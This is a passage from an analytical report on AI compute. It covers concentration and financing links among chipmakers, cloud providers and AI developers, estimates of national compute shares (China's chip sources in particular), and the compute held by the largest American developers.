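Concentration also looks lower because every link belongs to two companies, so no company can have more than half of the total. If Nvidia supplied all 739 other companies in the compute network and there were no other links, its share would be 50% and the HHI about 2,500. The same monopoly would score 10,000 on a market-share index. The score of 540 is therefore no evidence that compute is widely spread. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

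The number of links a company has can be a poor measure of its output. TSMC makes the current AI chips of all four of the largest American designers, but it ranks only eighth in the compute network when the researchers count each company's partners outside its own cluster. Nvidia has 165 such partners, OpenAI 28 and TSMC 27. Ranking companies by the direction of supply gives a more sensible result, with TSMC furthest upstream.

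The choice of starting points also favours some companies. Nvidia is among the 36, but AMD, TSMC, Broadcom, Oracle and CoreWeave are not. The software searches for Nvidia's deals directly, but finds AMD's only when they come up in a search for another company. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and add that the map misses most documents that are behind paywalls or not in English, and that press releases can be exaggerated.

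Entries can also be out of date, because each one describes a relationship as it stood when its source document appeared. One entry lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while an April 2026 article in the same dataset describes the partnership as "not exclusive".

The map is more useful for finding alliances. An algorithm that groups companies with many shared partners puts OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon. Researchers can use these groups to decide whose contracts to look for, although 55% of links are between companies in different groups.

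### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission has examined some of the most important contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Ferguson, joined by a second commissioner, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

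The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to a share of the developers' revenue. They also had, to varying degrees, exclusivity, consultation or control rights, which in some cases included board seats. The cloud companies could see sensitive technical and financial information about developers whose models competed with their own. In return, the developers got cheaper computing and a way to reach customers.

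The contracts also required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". In an invented example, a cloud company buys $4 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer must spend $3 billion of that on the company's cloud. If the service costs $2 billion to provide, the cloud company has acquired the shares at a net cost of $3 billion, and it can also report $3 billion of revenue. That revenue is poor evidence that anyone else wants to pay for the computing, although the developer does use it.

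The publicly reported investments add up to $24.3 billion, in line with the "more than $20 billion" in the Federal Trade Commission's summary. The $24.3 billion includes money that companies had promised to invest. Microsoft described its $13 billion in its accounts as "total funding commitments", and Google had agreed to invest "up to" $2 billion of its $2.55 billion.

The next table combines the staff's findings with later evidence from Cen and colleagues' dataset and from Nvidia.

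| Link | Equity | Rights | Compute terms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion, paid or promised | Access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, no longer exclusive | OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Equity 2024, compute 2025, rights 2026 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | Some consultation, control or exclusivity rights | Much of the investment to go on Amazon's cloud | 2024 |
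| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion, partly "up to" | Some consultation, control or exclusivity rights | Much of the investment to go on Google's cloud | 2023–2024 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $30 billion, as reported | One planned site reserved almost entirely for Nvidia hardware | Guarantees of up to $105 billion for that site | Equity February 2026, guarantees August 2026 |

The two Anthropic rows are now mainly of historical interest because they predate Anthropic's $21 billion order for Google's TPUs, which is more than eight times what Google had agreed to invest. The size of an investment also doesn't show how many votes came with it, because a company can sell non-voting shares.

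The Microsoft row shows how quickly such terms change. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, reported in October 2025, is about 18 times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. It ties OpenAI to Microsoft's data centres for years, although OpenAI can now use others too.

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and partly owns it. Nvidia also commits to rent capacity from cloud companies that buy its hardware, an arrangement that would suit a company like CoreWeave. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported $36 billion of these commitments to "AI clouds", which it did not name. A cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. If no other customer appears, Nvidia pays rent on chips it has just sold. The contract is therefore circular only when demand is weak, which is when the cloud company would otherwise struggle to pay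 for the chips.

### A loop on the map may not be a loop of money

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. Cen and colleagues list several loops in their network, but a loop of links doesn't prove that any money went round it.

A chain of investments connects Microsoft to its customer OpenAI, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft paid for its own sales. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys cloud services from Microsoft. But a news report had already described G42 as a founding partner of MGX in March 2024, before Microsoft announced its investment. OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of these services is also more than 160 times what Microsoft invested in G42.

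### Testing the loop between Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia's link to OpenAI is a better test, because Nvidia has paid or promised money to a developer that runs its models on Nvidia chips. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) counts three versions of this support in less than a year.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in ten equal instalments. In return, OpenAI would install up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and buy millions of Nvidia's processors. That November, Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its quarterly results. But Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* reports that the letter never became a contract. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was saying that the $100 billion was "never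 a commitment". An announcement in a company's official results therefore doesn't prove that the companies have signed a contract.

Reporters also gave inconsistent figures. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents from that February alone about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, some of which put it at $100 billion and others at about $20 billion. Kumar, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the replacement deal was for up to $30 billion of ordinary equity, without the instalments tied to new capacity.

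Nvidia's accounts help to show how much of the $30 billion it had paid, although they combine all its private shareholdings. Nvidia reported that these rose from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion in its first quarter, which ended on 26 April 2026, partly because their value increased. Purchases minus sales came to $31.0 billion for the half-year to 26 July and $13.1 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $17.9 billion for the first.

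Nvidia had almost certainly not paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by 26 April. To do so, it would have had to sell at least $12.1 billion of other private shares that quarter, but it raised only $7.2 billion from selling shares of any kind in the whole half-year. It could have paid the full amount by 26 July, but only if its net purchases of shares in all other private companies came to about $1 billion. It had also promised another $25 billion to AI developers and other private companies, and some of that money may be for OpenAI.

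The money's return to Nvidia is even harder to trace. OpenAI mostly rents its chips, so Nvidia's money would pass through companies such as Oracle or CoreWeave before it came back as orders. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $334 billion in the year to October 2026. If Nvidia had paid the full $30 billion and all of it had come back within that year, it would have made up 9% of this revenue, which is a rough upper limit on the share that came from Nvidia's own investment.

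Borrowing could make the effect larger. SpaceXAI planned a financing vehicle for its chips at Colossus 2 that would use $7.5 billion of equity to support $20 billion of spending. At that ratio, Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI could support $80 billion of purchases, or 24% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. This is an extreme case because OpenAI also has to pay salaries and other suppliers. So the claim that Nvidia mainly pays for its own sales is wrong for the OpenAI investment alone, though Nvidia's investments in other customers would add to the total.

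AMD's October 2025 deal to supply OpenAI with up to six gigawatts of capacity lets OpenAI become a part-owner of its supplier, the reverse of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. The deal gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, for 160 million AMD shares worth more than $26 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $156 billion. If OpenAI eventually receives all the shares for little or nothing, AMD will in effect have given it a discount of about 17% on the equipment.

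### A guarantee instead of cash

Nvidia's latest support for OpenAI is a guarantee, which requires payment only if something goes wrong. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that the figure was under $120 billion by mid-August. The signed guarantees are capped at $105 billion.

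The guarantees cover part of the rent and power costs for an OpenAI affiliate at a site in Pike County, Ohio, that is planned to have about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on that part of the site begins, and Nvidia expects the builders to finish the first of nine phases in the financial year that ends in January 2029. The amount at risk should then fall over each 20-year lease. The guarantees end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

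In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Epoch AI estimates that the first set of computing equipment would cost about $110 billion, much of which would go to Nvidia. Nvidia has therefore risked losing up to $105 billion over two decades to win orders of roughly the same size.

The guarantees are good evidence of Nvidia's influence over which chips OpenAI uses in Ohio. OpenAI cannot simply switch the site to AMD if AMD's next processor is better. But the exclusivity applies to only one site, and OpenAI has other suppliers. Nothing in the published terms gives Nvidia a say over which models OpenAI trains there or who may use them.

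| Form of support | Announced or reported | What the records confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in instalments | $100 billion | A letter of intent that never became a contract |
| Ordinary equity | Up to $30 billion | Not fully paid by 26 April 2026, possibly paid by 26 July |
| Lease and power guarantees | $250 billion, then under $120 billion | Signed, with a limit of $105 billion, payable only on default |

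### Telling influence from ordinary supply

A large order or a minority shareholding doesn't by itself show that one company can direct another. The following contract terms would help to show whether it can.

| Term | Consistent with ordinary supply | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | None, or in proportion to a small stake | A veto, a board seat or a right to be consulted on major decisions |
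| Exclusivity | The customer may buy elsewhere | The customer must use the investor's chips or cloud |
| Link between investment and purchases | Separate contracts | Investment arrives only as the customer buys |
| Minimum spending | A short commitment at market prices | A long one that uses up most of the customer's budget |
| Access in a shortage | The same rules for all customers | The investor can put its partner first or cut it off |
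| Information | Only what is needed to run the service | Access to models, costs or customer data |
| Leaving | Notice and a modest fee | Penalties, or loss of shares or funding |

Some of these signs also have innocent explanations. A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer will want a long commitment, whether or not it owns shares in the customer. An exclusive contract is stronger evidence, especially when it comes with financing that the customer could not get elsewhere.

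Companies can disclose most terms of these deals without harming their business. When ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI in September 2025, it announced that it would hold about 11% of the shares and a seat on an advisory committee. These terms show that ASML gained some influence over Mistral's strategy but not control of the company.

Nvidia's disclosure about Ohio is less complete. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that Nvidia blacked out the tenant's name in the guarantee contract it filed as an exhibit, though the main text of the filing identifies the tenant as an OpenAI affiliate. Nvidia's share purchase agreement with OpenAI would show what voting rights the shares carry, when each payment is due and whether any payment depends on OpenAI buying Nvidia's chips.

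## How AI compute is divided between countries

Governments, like companies, can have power over chips they do not own. The United States can apply its laws to a data centre in Texas whoever owns it, regulate an American company that runs servers in Malaysia, and stop Nvidia from selling to a buyer in China. A country's share of AI compute therefore depends on whether an analyst counts the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies can rent.

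### Shares from a list of supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of over 500 systems and counted chips by location. The United States hosted about 75% of their total performance in early 2025 and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which were strong in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

The dataset includes a system if it was on a single campus, contained chips suitable for training AI models and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of roughly 2,000 H100s to qualify. Most entries came from company announcements, a list of notable AI models and the Top500, a supercomputer ranking that owners enter voluntarily. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20%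 of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

The national shares are wrong when owners in one country publish more about their compute than owners in another. If the dataset contained 15% of every country's compute, the shares would be exactly right despite the low coverage. But differences in coverage within the researchers' range of 10–20% are enough to change the shares noticeably.

| Assumed coverage | United States | China | Others |
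|---|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 10% of Chinese compute, 20% of everyone else's | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 10% of American compute, 20% of everyone else's | 86% | 9% | 6% |

There are reasons to suspect both kinds of error. Chinese owners may have become more secretive, although Pilz and colleagues argue that this has not affected their coverage. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used later data from the same project, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be lower than estimated, because the American data are incomplete too. Google, for example, probably owns more AI compute than any other company but publishes very little about where its TPUs are.

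The researchers believe that the overall distribution is broadly representative. They may be right, but the dataset is too incomplete to show it. The safest conclusion is that the United States had a large majority, because its share is well above half in all three rows of the table.

### Newer shares from customs records

Epoch AI last updated this dataset in March 2026. Its newer AI Chip Imports explorer is more useful for national shares because it starts from trade and production totals and does not depend on finding individual sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself.

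If those shares had also been true in early 2025, the supercomputer dataset would have captured Chinese systems about 1.4 times as fully as American ones, whereas Chinese secrecy would have the opposite effect. China's share may instead have fallen between the two dates, since American companies were adding compute very quickly. The two methods agree on the rough size of the American share, and their errors have different causes.

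Chips that cross borders inside other products remain a problem for the explorer. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many semiconductors of all kinds do so. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, but it makes only roughly 10% of them and its reported chip imports are just 3% of the world total. Roughly another 10% of global production must therefore enter the country inside phones, computers and other goods.

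### Cloud regions and compute sovereignty

Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins carried out a census of public cloud regions, which are local groups of data centres through which a provider sells computing. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) summarises their result as a division of the world into three. Countries in the "Compute North" host cloud GPUs suitable for developing models, those in the "Compute South" host GPUs suited mainly to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no significant AI compute.

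These categories describe what customers can rent in a country, which matters to a start-up or a government that wants to keep its data at home. They are much less useful for working out national shares, because a region with 500 GPUs counts the same as one with 50,000. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that the presence of a cloud region does not show how many AI chips it has or what they cost to rent.

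A census of public clouds also leaves out supercomputers that governments run for researchers, such as Japan's ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. Private clusters are a far larger omission. Meta and SpaceXAI together own about 14% of the world's AI compute, mostly for their own use. Much of this private capacity is in the United States, so adding it to the census would make compute look even more unequally divided between countries. It would barely change the figures for most countries in the Compute Desert, which have no large private clusters either.

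In later work the same researchers separated three questions that national figures usually combine: which country the chips are in, which country the cloud provider comes from, and which country the chip designer comes from. A European government might find that an American provider owns all the cloud GPUs in its territory and that Nvidia designed them all. It could inspect the data centres and enforce its privacy laws there, but the US government could order the provider to stop serving a customer or block the next shipment of chips. "Compute sovereignty", a state's ability to rely on AI compute under its own control, is therefore a matter of degree.

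The American share of AI compute depends on whether it is measured by location, ownership or chip design. About 72% of recent AI compute is in the United States. American companies own at least 78% of the world's total, counting only the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. American companies also designed about 97% of the compute in Epoch AI's count of chips sold by the end of 2025, with Huawei and Cambricon accounting for the other 3% or so. The dates of these figures don't match exactly, so the six-point gap between location and ownership is only weak evidence that American companies keep more compute abroad than foreign companies keep in the United States. The gap between 72% and 97% is too large to be explained by the difference in dates.

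### China's legal purchases

China is the hardest country to measure because its companies get AI compute in four ways, each of which leaves a different kind of record. They buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, buy Chinese chips and rent capacity abroad.

China's legal purchases of foreign chips are the best documented. After the United States restricted exports of its best chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold weaker versions for the Chinese market, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from Nvidia's reported revenue from these products and its statements about sales in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all legal purchases from foreign makers at just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 395,000 to 570,000. About 20,000 of that came from AMD, which leaves around 440,000 for Nvidia.

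H20s make up about half of the total. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 H20s is an estimate, not a direct count. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which is about 1.4 to 1.8 million chips at Epoch AI's range of prices.

The unit of measurement matters more than the price. At 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, 1.5 million H20s come to just 224,000 H100e. But the chip has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million. That is about as large as the whole uncertainty over smuggling. (A fair comparison would have to convert every other country's chips in the same way.)

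### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody publishes records of smuggled chips, so researchers have to work from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts from indictments and news investigations. Publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived, then divides it by the proportion of smuggling that it thinks investigators and reporters have detected:

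total smuggled = chips from known cases that arrived ÷ detection rate

If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's central value of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the top of its range, giving 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

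Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI acknowledges that none of them may have gone to China.

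The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, based on what journalists found. The range for sales per seller is far wider, from about 200 to 12,000 chips.

| Calculation | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
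| Grey market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval starts higher than either of the others because Epoch AI averages random draws from both calculations, and a very low draw from one is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. This method would be reasonable for independent measurements, but the two calculations share several cases and may include some of the same chips. A more cautious reader could use the full span, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

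Other published estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than his in chips and 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The overlap is only weak confirmation, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation closely follows the CNAS method.

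Trade statistics are more independent. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e at the ratio of price to computing capacity that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods or recording their origin, so the difference does not measure smuggling. But it does make a smuggled total of only a few tens of thousands of H100e hard to believe.

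Evidence from buyers is consistent with this. Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres. These plans do not prove that the companies obtained the chips.

### Chips made in China

The main estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 range from Bernstein's 390,000 H100e to Epoch AI's upper limit of 620,000. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If each was worth about a third of an H100, they add about 65,000 H100e.

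Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese owners. There is good evidence for this. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan for a full international launch. But Huawei does send limited volumes to a few other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

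Epoch AI also concluded from the chip ownership dataset that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute, but this is true only of legally acquired chips. Adding the central estimate for smuggling gives Nvidia about 1.1 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, against about 600,000 for Huawei. Anyone who uses the claim to argue that China no longer depends on American chips should account for smuggling.

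Huawei is also falling further behind Nvidia in the amount of compute it produces. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, of which Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei can use. By 2028 that ratio may fall to 11, but Nvidia's lead in performance per chip is likely to grow.

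*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the stronger claim that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's production in 2025 is 530,000 H100e. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 53 million, so Nvidia would have to sell more than 106 million H100e in 2027, over five times the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. The gap is real, but the claim is probably exaggerated or based on a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

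### A low and a high total

These estimates give a range for the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) | How researchers infer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 395,000 | 570,000 | Revenue divided by price |
| Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 290,000 | 1,600,000 | Known cases and grey-market sales |
| Huawei, 2025 | 390,000 | 620,000 | Analysts' production estimates |
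| Huawei, 2024 | 65,000 | 65,000 | Production estimate and assumed conversion |
| Cambricon, 2025 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Units in its annual report |
| Total | 1,170,000 | 2,885,000 | |

Out of a world total of 20 million H100e, China would have had between 6% and 14%. The middle estimates add up to about 1.75 million, or 9%, close to the 10% in the customs-based explorer. The true range is probably narrower than the table's, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all too high. But the table leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and the US Commerce Department's lower figure of 200,000 chips for Huawei. Even if all of these were the newer 910C, which is worth 0.76 of an H100, they would add up to 152,000 H100e, reducing the low total to about 930,000.

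Different estimates of smuggling account for about three quarters of the gap between the low and high totals, so better data on Huawei's factories or Nvidia's prices would narrow the range for China's share only a little. If the wider range for smuggling is used, which goes up to 2.3 million, the high total would be about 3.6 million, or 18% of the world's compute.

### What Horinger confirms

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia allows a partial check on these totals. It held an estimated 81,000 H100e in November 2026, with 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Three buildings were in use. The first had been running since June 2025, satellite images showed the second operating by May 2026, and the third followed in August. A fourth building should bring the site to 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026.

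A separate Epoch AI report that month put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which implies about 1.16 million H100e for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's database lists 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2, which would make Horinger 5.5% as large. The difference is unimportant, but the comparison goes out of date quickly when one of the sites is growing so fast.

The evidence for Horinger's power supply is fairly strong. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the four buildings could draw 286 MW. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared this with a 304 MW electrical substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Neither figure matches the estimate exactly, but both are close enough that it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

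The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, but it bases this partly on Huawei's sales and the usual delay before chips start running. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence of those sales. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the wider Horinger district. If the rate for Huawei's buildings were 50%, the site would have only about 53,000 H100e.

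Horinger shows why electricity is a poor measure for comparing the two countries. The site has 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 5.5% of its computing capacity. Each megawatt supports about 480 H100e at Horinger and 1,180 at Colossus 2, a ratio of about 2.5. Xataka reports that SemiAnalysis found the same ratio for the efficiency of Nvidia's latest chips. A country that relied on Huawei's chips would look about two and a half times as strong if measured by megawatts rather than by computing capacity.

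At the end of 2025, only the first building was operating, with 19,000 H100e. That is about 1% of the middle estimate of China's total, so most of China's AI compute must be elsewhere. Some of it may be in sites like Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which could reach 151,000 H100e by December 2027. A dataset that includes only one or two famous campuses would badly understate China's total.

### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

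Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit this, with restrictions on certain customers and uses. Chinese companies can train and run models on these chips, even though they don't own them and the chips don't appear in customs records as Chinese imports.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies could use 4.6 million H100e, of which 1 million was in foreign clouds. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that cites the South China Morning Post. A high estimate helps the institute's argument that the US government should tighten its rules on remote access, but that is no reason to dismiss its figures.

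ChinaTalk arrives at a much lower total of about 2.8 million H100e, including remote access. It reached nearly the same number by starting from the demand for compute rather than from the supply of chips. (The two figures of 2.8 million measure different things, and readers could easily confuse them.)

Subtracting the foreign cloud capacity from the institute's total leaves 3.6 million H100e inside China in late 2026. If China had about 1.75 million at the end of 2025, its stock would have had to double in less than a year. If it had 2.9 million, the high total, its stock would have had to grow by only a quarter. Either the institute assumes China had more chips to begin with, probably because of smuggling, or it believes Chinese companies acquired chips very quickly in 2026.

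Adding rented capacity also creates a double-counting problem. Suppose a Chinese company rents 100,000 H100e in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. The chips belong to Malaysia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use. Each figure is correct, but adding China's 4.6 million to other countries' totals by location counts the rented chips twice unless the host countries' totals exclude them.

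The total also overstates China's control, because some of the compute is rented. Washington could forbid American providers to serve Chinese customers, but it could not easily take back an H20 that has arrived in Shenzhen. The Institute for Progress expects American companies to have designed about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, about 2.9 million H100e of that American-designed compute would be inside China and would keep running even if Washington cut off remote access.

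### Export licences in 2026

Export licences seem to be a more official source. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to sell China the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are much more powerful than the H20. Exporters must show that the sales do not reduce the supply for American customers, and must submit chips for independent testing in the United States. The Chinese buyers need procedures for complying with the export rules, ServerNews reports.

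Counting chips licensed for export can overstate a country's compute, because a licensed sale may not take place. By May 2026, Nvidia had received licences and orders for the H200 but had shipped none to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. American rules required the buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

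Nvidia's annual report supports this account. The company said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and left sales there out of its forecast. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI GPUs to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years.

The CFR analysis considered what would happen if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 does the same amount of arithmetic per second as an H100, so these exports would add 3 million H100e, more than the high estimate for all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. As of May, the United States had exported no H200s to China that year.

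Licence records would be useful only if the US Commerce Department published the number of chips shipped under each licence, with the model, date and country of use. That would settle the legal part of China's total. Measuring rented capacity would require cloud providers to report how much AI compute they supply to companies with a Chinese parent, including through foreign subsidiaries. The largest uncertainty would remain until someone compared Nvidia's sales records with physical inspections of the data centres where its chips are supposed to be.

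## Whether the developers with the most compute have the best models

A chip's owner and location do not show whose models run on it. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five large American developers use for research, training and inference. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most at the end of 2025. The same three companies have set every record since March 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. Compute may not fully explain their lead, because at the end of 2024 Anthropic probably had no more of it than Meta or xAI, neither of which has ever held the record.

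### The five largest users

The medians and intervals below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each median divided by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute operating worldwide at the time.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
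| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

"Use" here means having the chips available, so a rented chip counts even while it is idle. Epoch AI (2026) believes these five had more compute than any other developers. However, its data do not include Chinese developers, and it says it started with American companies partly because it knows them best.

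OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in compute is too small to rely on. The two estimates rest on almost entirely different evidence, so one could easily be too high while the other is too low. Anthropic's interval also overlaps with OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had less compute, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### Turning 1.9 gigawatts into chips

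OpenAI's figure is one of the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this to H100e. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling shortly before.

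With its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts. A chip in one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times the work. Epoch AI's model gives OpenAI roughly 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation for each newer Blackwell. For every 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell, the calculation is

computing capacity = 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

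power = 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts

That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,900 MW would power 1.8 million. The published median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million, because the full model also includes some older chips and other uncertainties.

The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's "1.9 gigawatts" meant IT power alone or the power of whole buildings, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the figure meaning IT power. If it meant whole buildings, and they used 1.4 times the IT power, OpenAI would have had only about 1.3 million H100e.

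Spending data provide a check on estimates of compute based on power. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of 2025, divided it by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power estimate. The two methods disagree more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

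Neither method settles whether to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. OpenAI doesn't control these chips and could not move them to research, which is a good reason to leave them out.

### Laboratories inside Google and Meta

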